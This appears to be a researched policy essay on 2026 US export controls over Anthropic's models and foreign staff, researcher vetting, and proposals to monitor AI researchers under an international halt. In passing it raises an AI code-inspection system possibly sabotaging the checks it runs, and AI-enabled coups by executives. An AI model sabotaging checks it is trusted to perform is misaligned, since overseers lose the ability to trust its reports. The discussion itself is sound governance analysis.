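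Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Without seeing that assessment, outsiders cannot tell who was right about the jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the models, and the administration had been in conflict with the company since Anthropic refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein also notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if the concern was purely technical.

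Neither account involved any misconduct by Anthropic's foreign employees.

### How a rule about a model became a rule about staff

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first comes from a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told reporters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets the Bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied equally to Canadians, although Canada is not one of those countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

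It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software did not count. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the Bureau lacked that power. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user sees only the model's answers, never its code or weights, so it is hard to argue that the company has released the model to them.

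The government had two possible replies. A foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may give away some of the technology. An individual answer might also count as controlled technology, for example if it explained how to build a hacking tool. The second argument is stronger, but it would justify blocking only particular answers, and the order covered every use of both models.

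The law is clearer about weights. Letting a foreign person work directly with them probably counts as a release, because that person handles the technology itself. Customers never handle the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights would therefore apply to the company's foreign staff but not to ordinary users. The order's legal basis was strongest for those staff, who had nothing to do with the reason for it. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could even bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

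Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that this reasoning treats access to a model like sharing technical knowledge. The same reasoning could also have applied to Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might be responsible for foreign employees and contractors whose software automatically sent requests to a controlled model.

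Some officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but companies objected and the idea stayed out of an executive order on AI in early June, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff suggests that excluding them was not his main aim.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once access was restored. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said that without clear rules, every company building on American AI faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

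### How many researchers come from abroad

AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many people Anthropic had to bar. Just Security collects the available figures, but they measure something slightly different.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons.

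MacroPolo, a think tank project that tracks AI researchers, looked at people who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024. It found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers now worked at American institutions. The 72 per cent figure presumably covers only people who published at these conferences. A Chinese degree is also only a rough guide to nationality, and someone who came to the United States as a student may since have become a citizen.

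Even so, the figures show that a broad ban would affect many more researchers than the few dozen bomb designers governments once tried to guard.

### Ban, licence or control plan

A ban by nationality is the simplest policy to run, and it would have stopped A. Q. Khan. But export law's definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents, so a ban that used it would have missed Linwei Ding at Google, who was a permanent resident. It would also have missed Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, who was one too, according to Mint.

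Each application for an individual licence covers one foreign person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. They can attach conditions to an approval. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. That is manageable for a handful of jobs, but it would be hard to sustain if hundreds of researchers needed a new licence for every model. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

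A technology control plan is an organisation's written procedure for deciding who can see controlled technology and under what conditions. Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have used them for decades. The Bureau expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that AI companies use such plans to match each person's vetting to the harm their access could do. Companies would still apply for licences where the law required them, but would need far fewer.

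| Job | Why the access matters | Vetting under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | Rarely needs controlled information | Check immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Tester of weapons-related outputs | May get the model to produce controlled information about weapons or hacking | Also review travel, contacts and financial ties with countries of concern |
| Someone able to move model weights | Could give a rival the whole model | Also a detailed questionnaire, a review based on security-clearance guidelines, and continuous checks |

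The ordinary engineer could start work almost at once, whether Canadian or Chinese. The company would record her prompts and the model's outputs. A log of the documents she opened would not be enough, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains.

The tester's job is harder to fit into the plan, because a company cannot always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the ordinary export rules or the stricter ones for military technology. Under the stricter rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a Chinese tester would probably have to stay out of some weapons tests even after passing every check. He could still use the model for other work. A Canadian tester might need a licence, depending on what the test was likely to produce.

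The company cannot judge from nationality alone whether to trust someone who can move model weights, because an American in debt or under threat could do as much damage as a foreign national. The deeper review covers money problems and foreign influence, but it has the same limits here as in biodefence laboratories. Requiring a second person to approve any transfer of weights would help regardless of who held the job.

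The review of contacts could also become a ban in another way. Military export rules treat continuing contact with a country's nationals as one possible warning sign. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week has such contact, and so do most other Chinese nationals. If reviewers treat family calls as disqualifying, the plan will exclude nearly the same people as a ban would. The plan works only if reviewers look for something more specific, such as payments from a state laboratory or meetings with its recruiters.

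Companies also need help with the deeper checks. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that California's rule letting applicants see reports about themselves can prevent checks for foreign influence. Under NSPM-11, the June memorandum that offered companies help with vetting, the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation, which might ease this problem.

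### The case for treating nationality as a risk

In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the department's 17 national laboratories, which had a leading part in a new government programme to speed up AI. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were cleared to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the department could not properly vet so many applicants (The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026)). In June two senior Republican senators again called for limits, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026).

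The point about intimidation deserves the most weight, because it applies even to loyal researchers. Even if vetting establishes that a researcher is honest today, someone could threaten her brother next year. China already makes some AI specialists' families ask permission to travel, so it is plainly willing to use relatives to influence behaviour. But a ban on Chinese nationals would not cover an American citizen with a brother in Shanghai, who is open to the same pressure.

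Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI, applies a similar argument to companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, called foreign nationals at AI companies a potential national security threat and said a spy could gain useful information without stealing a whole model, just by learning what a company is working on and with whom. She is right that such information is valuable, though American employees can pass it on too. The group's October platform proposed visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). These would affect people before they could become permanent residents, which would close a gap in export law. They would also turn away students years before anyone knew whether they would work on something sensitive.

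### The case that exclusion helps rivals

Opponents of exclusion expect many of the excluded researchers to work for competitors. China recruits scientists abroad through programmes such as Qiming, and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. President Xi Jinping wants China to have an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035. Just Security argues that American companies would lose good people even without a formal ban, if researchers came to expect the government to limit their work. One precedent is Qian Xuesen, who decided to leave the United States after losing his clearance.

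Nobody has yet measured how many researchers left or turned down American jobs because of the June order. It lasted less than three weeks, and most people would not move to another country over that. A permanent ban would give researchers more reason to leave, and its effects could be hard to reverse. A Chinese researcher who went home and became important there might need permission to travel abroad again, so an American company might not be able to rehire him even after the US lifted the ban.

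The two sides are partly talking about different people. The senators were discussing government laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, while Just Security was discussing companies that compete for staff around the world. A ban is easier to justify where few foreigners work and the secrets are unusually dangerous. At a company where a large share of the best researchers come from abroad, it would have to prevent a great deal of theft to justify losing them. Neither side has shown how much theft foreign staff commit compared with Americans.

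### Rules and bills since June

The government has not repeated the order, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model. He said he expected more rules on frontier models.

The Bureau's next major rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on where the company or its parent has its headquarters, not on the user's nationality.

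The same rule formally removed the only export control written specifically for model weights (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 for the largest closed models, with an exemption for some foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it. Companies no longer have even an unenforced text from which to infer how the government might treat foreign staff who handle weights.

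The November push in Congress for new export controls in the annual defence bill was about chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Congress that meets in January is likely to consider bills requiring developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). For now, an AI company that hires a Canadian engineer cannot tell from the published rules whether she will need a licence to use its next model.

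## Proposals to monitor AI researchers, and how long they will stay scarce

The June order sorted researchers by nationality. A more ambitious proposal would have governments track everyone who could advance frontier AI, whatever their nationality, and bar them from some kinds of research. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its staff think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, and they want an international halt until researchers know how to make such AI safe.

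### How many people would governments have to watch?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people critical to frontier AI in the hundreds. It calls this a common belief and cites one interview in support, in which David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Luan was describing people who could take charge of such a project, so more people than that could contribute usefully to one.

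Their next figure, about 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, is better supported. They added up the contributors that developers had named for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail for their contributors to be counted.

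They also say that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but do not explain how they got this number. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, citing the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million students who have taken a popular online course in machine learning.

The number of inspectors needed and the number of honest researchers wrongly suspected both depend heavily on which group is monitored. Suppose that one inspector can keep track of 50 people, and that the checks wrongly cast suspicion on 3 per cent of honest researchers each year. Both figures are invented to give a sense of scale.

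| Group | People | Inspectors needed | Honest people under suspicion each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier AI | 500 | 10 | 15 |
| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Anyone with basic skills | 10 million | 200,000 | 300,000 |

A government that only wants to protect its companies' secrets can concentrate on the first two groups, but one that wants to stop progress everywhere must also worry about a graduate student with a good idea, who may not be in either group.

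### What the draft agreement would forbid

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs and monitors medium-sized ones. Owners would have to house any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on chips would not work for long if research continued. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about four chips five years from now, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers to enforce the limits.

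Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on training a model across many scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspection. An international body would classify this research as either controlled, in which case governments would monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

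Article IX requires each country to set up an agency that knows the researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article X protects whistleblowers and lets inspectors visit a suspicious site within 24 hours, with up to 20 such visits a year in any one country.

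A serious weakness of these surprise inspections is that the United States and China could each block visits to their own laboratories. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council, and those two countries would be its first members. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, but a few people with a small cluster are much harder to find than a missile factory.

### Persuading people to talk

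*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying restrictions on AI research, but leaves open which research to ban. Many involve chips or computer code, but several depend on what researchers are willing to say.

Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project that no inspector would think to look for. The precedent is an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory would pay no penalty, so other governments would have to fund the reward. The draft agreement also promises asylum to informants and their families, but that promise is hardest to keep in the countries where informants most need it. A Chinese AI specialist, for example, might be unable to get family members out if they need permission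 to travel.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may at sites covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. They might find that two colleagues' accounts conflict, or that someone cannot account for a year of their time. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent mistreatment, but the official's presence would make it harder for the researcher to accuse that country of cheating. Scher suggests adding lie detection because even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. False alarms would be as much of a problem as they are in screening for spies.

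A cheaper method is to have five or more employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. A cheating company would have to find several people willing to risk prison. Scher thinks the statements would fail against a highly competent adversary. Compartmentalisation would make it easy for such a company to choose signatories who know nothing about the research.

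### Watching the work

Since 1978 the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Auditors stationed at AI companies could similarly notice if staff quietly resumed forbidden work. But AI researchers rewrite their code every day, far more often than a power plant changes, and only a capable researcher could judge what the changes do. An auditor from China who spent a year inside OpenAI would also pick up some of its tacit knowledge, which American export rules are supposed to keep from leaving.

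To avoid this, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests having an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the project breaks the rules. Scher also favours automated code review for known organisations, but he notes that inspectors would need to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the checks.

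A stricter option is to make researchers work in guarded rooms without personal devices, on computers that record their activity. Intelligence agencies already use such rooms, and companies study badge records and network traffic to catch employees who secretly hold a second job. Such monitoring could expose someone who used an employer's chips for a forbidden experiment, but it would not expose someone who worked out the idea at home and tested it on a friend's computers.

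Governments could also review papers before publication. Since the early 1950s, the United States has had the power to keep some patent applications secret, and its "born secret" rule covers nuclear weapons designs. Reviewers could stop a researcher from unwittingly publishing a dangerous method. But they would learn nothing about a secret project, because its members would not submit papers. They might be too late even for honest researchers, who often share code long before they write a paper.

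Auditors, guarded rooms and publication review all require inspectors to know where the researchers work. That is a good reason to agree with Scher that whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find hidden projects. He also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, but a large fall is plausible because most researchers want legal, paid jobs.

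Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest looking at ways to steer key researchers towards safer work, and cite the redirection of Soviet scientists as an example. They also ask whether countries in a coalition should change their immigration laws to attract and keep experts. Redirection would be very expensive while companies compete so hard for researchers. It would be much more practical after a ban, when many researchers would need jobs, as Soviet scientists did after 1991.

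### Would it be enough to watch the chips?

Inspectors would have less reason to follow people if every useful experiment needed a large data centre. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing each took. About half could have been developed on eight or fewer H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

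The draft agreement lets clusters twice that size go unmonitored. About half of the innovations could therefore have come from equipment that inspectors would never visit, which is a strong argument for paying attention to people as well.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he left out failed attempts and many later tests on larger models. The computing used for a typical innovation was also more than doubling each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

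Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important ideas improve efficiency mainly at large scale. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

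The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the task. It needed about an eighth of the computing that the older design did to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues measured this on models thousands of times smaller than today's best, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

The two studies are compatible. A small hidden team could have invented the transformer, and its members would have known from even an eightfold gain that they had found something. But Scher cites interviews in which people in the industry said that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. The team would therefore have struggled to pick out the best ideas, and could not have built a frontier model with them. Inspectors at large data centres could catch such a team when it tried to use its discovery, if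 they recognised the unfamiliar method.

It is less clear how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the first model, researchers and chips can easily replace each other. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and in it researchers can hardly replace chips, or chips researchers. A country short of chips would gain a great deal by recruiting foreign specialists if the first model is right, but little from hiring more people than its chips can support if the second is. Whitfill and Wu had limited data and could not say which model was correct.

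### When AI does the research

All these proposals are less useful if AI systems can replace the researchers. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude could run a well-defined experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but people still chose most of the goals.

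Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by taking 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asking its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had made poor choices, the score does not show that Claude has better judgement than people overall, and the improvement is more informative.

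Outside tests in the summer were less impressive. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked six of them to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made about 33 times faster. Each could spend up to $10,000. The two best achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while people had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent. METR (2026) also urged caution about researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In one Anthropic survey, only 4 of 18 people thought its model could replace a junior researcher, even after three months spent building tools around it.

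METR's view changed after it investigated Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR found no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part most important for predicting future progress.

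OpenAI gives a more mixed account. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes AI's growing contribution to its own development. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this could bring a great many basic advances as soon as 2027. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he attributes the company's rapid progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real research is messier than the tests. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than popular forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening.

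People may remain important even if only a small part of the work needs them. If a tenth of a project needs human judgement and AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes a tenth of the original time, however much AI is added. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of research where the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks as AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that chips for experiments or training could also become the limit.

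Specialists may therefore become more valuable before they become replaceable. If a few people with good judgement direct thousands of AI systems, losing one of those people could delay a company more than it does now, and governments would have fewer people to watch. That period could be short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to feed on itself, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. A simple forecast from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99 per cent automation of AI research at around 2032. METR might choose an earlier date now, because the forecast predates the investigation at Anthropic.

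Controls on researchers could become mostly ineffective at any time from 2027 to the early 2030s. After that, a group with enough chips and a stolen copy of a capable model could do without the specialists it failed to recruit, so governments would have to concentrate on guarding chips and model weights. Scher points out that AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though monitoring them would raise fewer legal and moral objections. The institute's draft could easily take effect too late, because its supporters accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

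### Repression, safety research and vague rules

Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression, wider surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A register of the few hundred most important people would help a state that wanted to recruit, threaten or kill them, as Israel's list of Iranian scientists did. An agreement would also give China a respectable reason to keep its own list of AI specialists and question everyone on it.

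Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first controls a superintelligent system, possibly between one and ten people, might gain unrivalled power. They also propose limits such as shared international control and narrowly defined powers. Their reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting a definite loss of freedom, which could last for decades under the draft, to prevent something that might not happen. The draft even invites governments to consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

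The restrictions could also slow the safety research meant to end the halt. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents found a much better way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Researchers needed access to a full-sized model to discover this limitation. The draft would let them study existing models, but it would prohibit building new ones of that size or making large changes to old ones. Many safety researchers have also worked on making models more capable, so inspectors would treat them as high-risk.

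Nobody can draw the boundary of forbidden research precisely, either. A better method for training a model on medical images might also improve general-purpose models, and its inventor might not know. If the most important ideas show their value only at large scale, a reviewer reading the plan for a small experiment cannot know either. The draft lets its international body change the definitions as the field develops, which is sensible but leaves researchers unsure what will be legal next year. If a mistake could mean prison, many would avoid any research close to the boundary.

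### When staff refuse

Scarce specialists also have some power over their employers, who depend on them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within a week. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its staff.

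The episode is an awkward example for those who want such a check, because the employees used their power against the board, whose job was to supervise the company. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Still, staff who can force a company to take back its chief executive could also refuse to help him do something dangerous or illegal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a broader version of this argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do those jobs needs far fewer people to agree. At an AI company, a few executives could use the most capable models in ways that most of the staff never hear about.

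Some controls in use or under discussion would weaken this check before automation does. A researcher who needs permission to leave the country, or who cannot work for a competitor for a year, has less leverage over an employer. Whistleblower protection would strengthen the check by making refusal safer. It is also among the easiest measures on Scher's list to adopt, since it requires neither a treaty nor a register of researchers.
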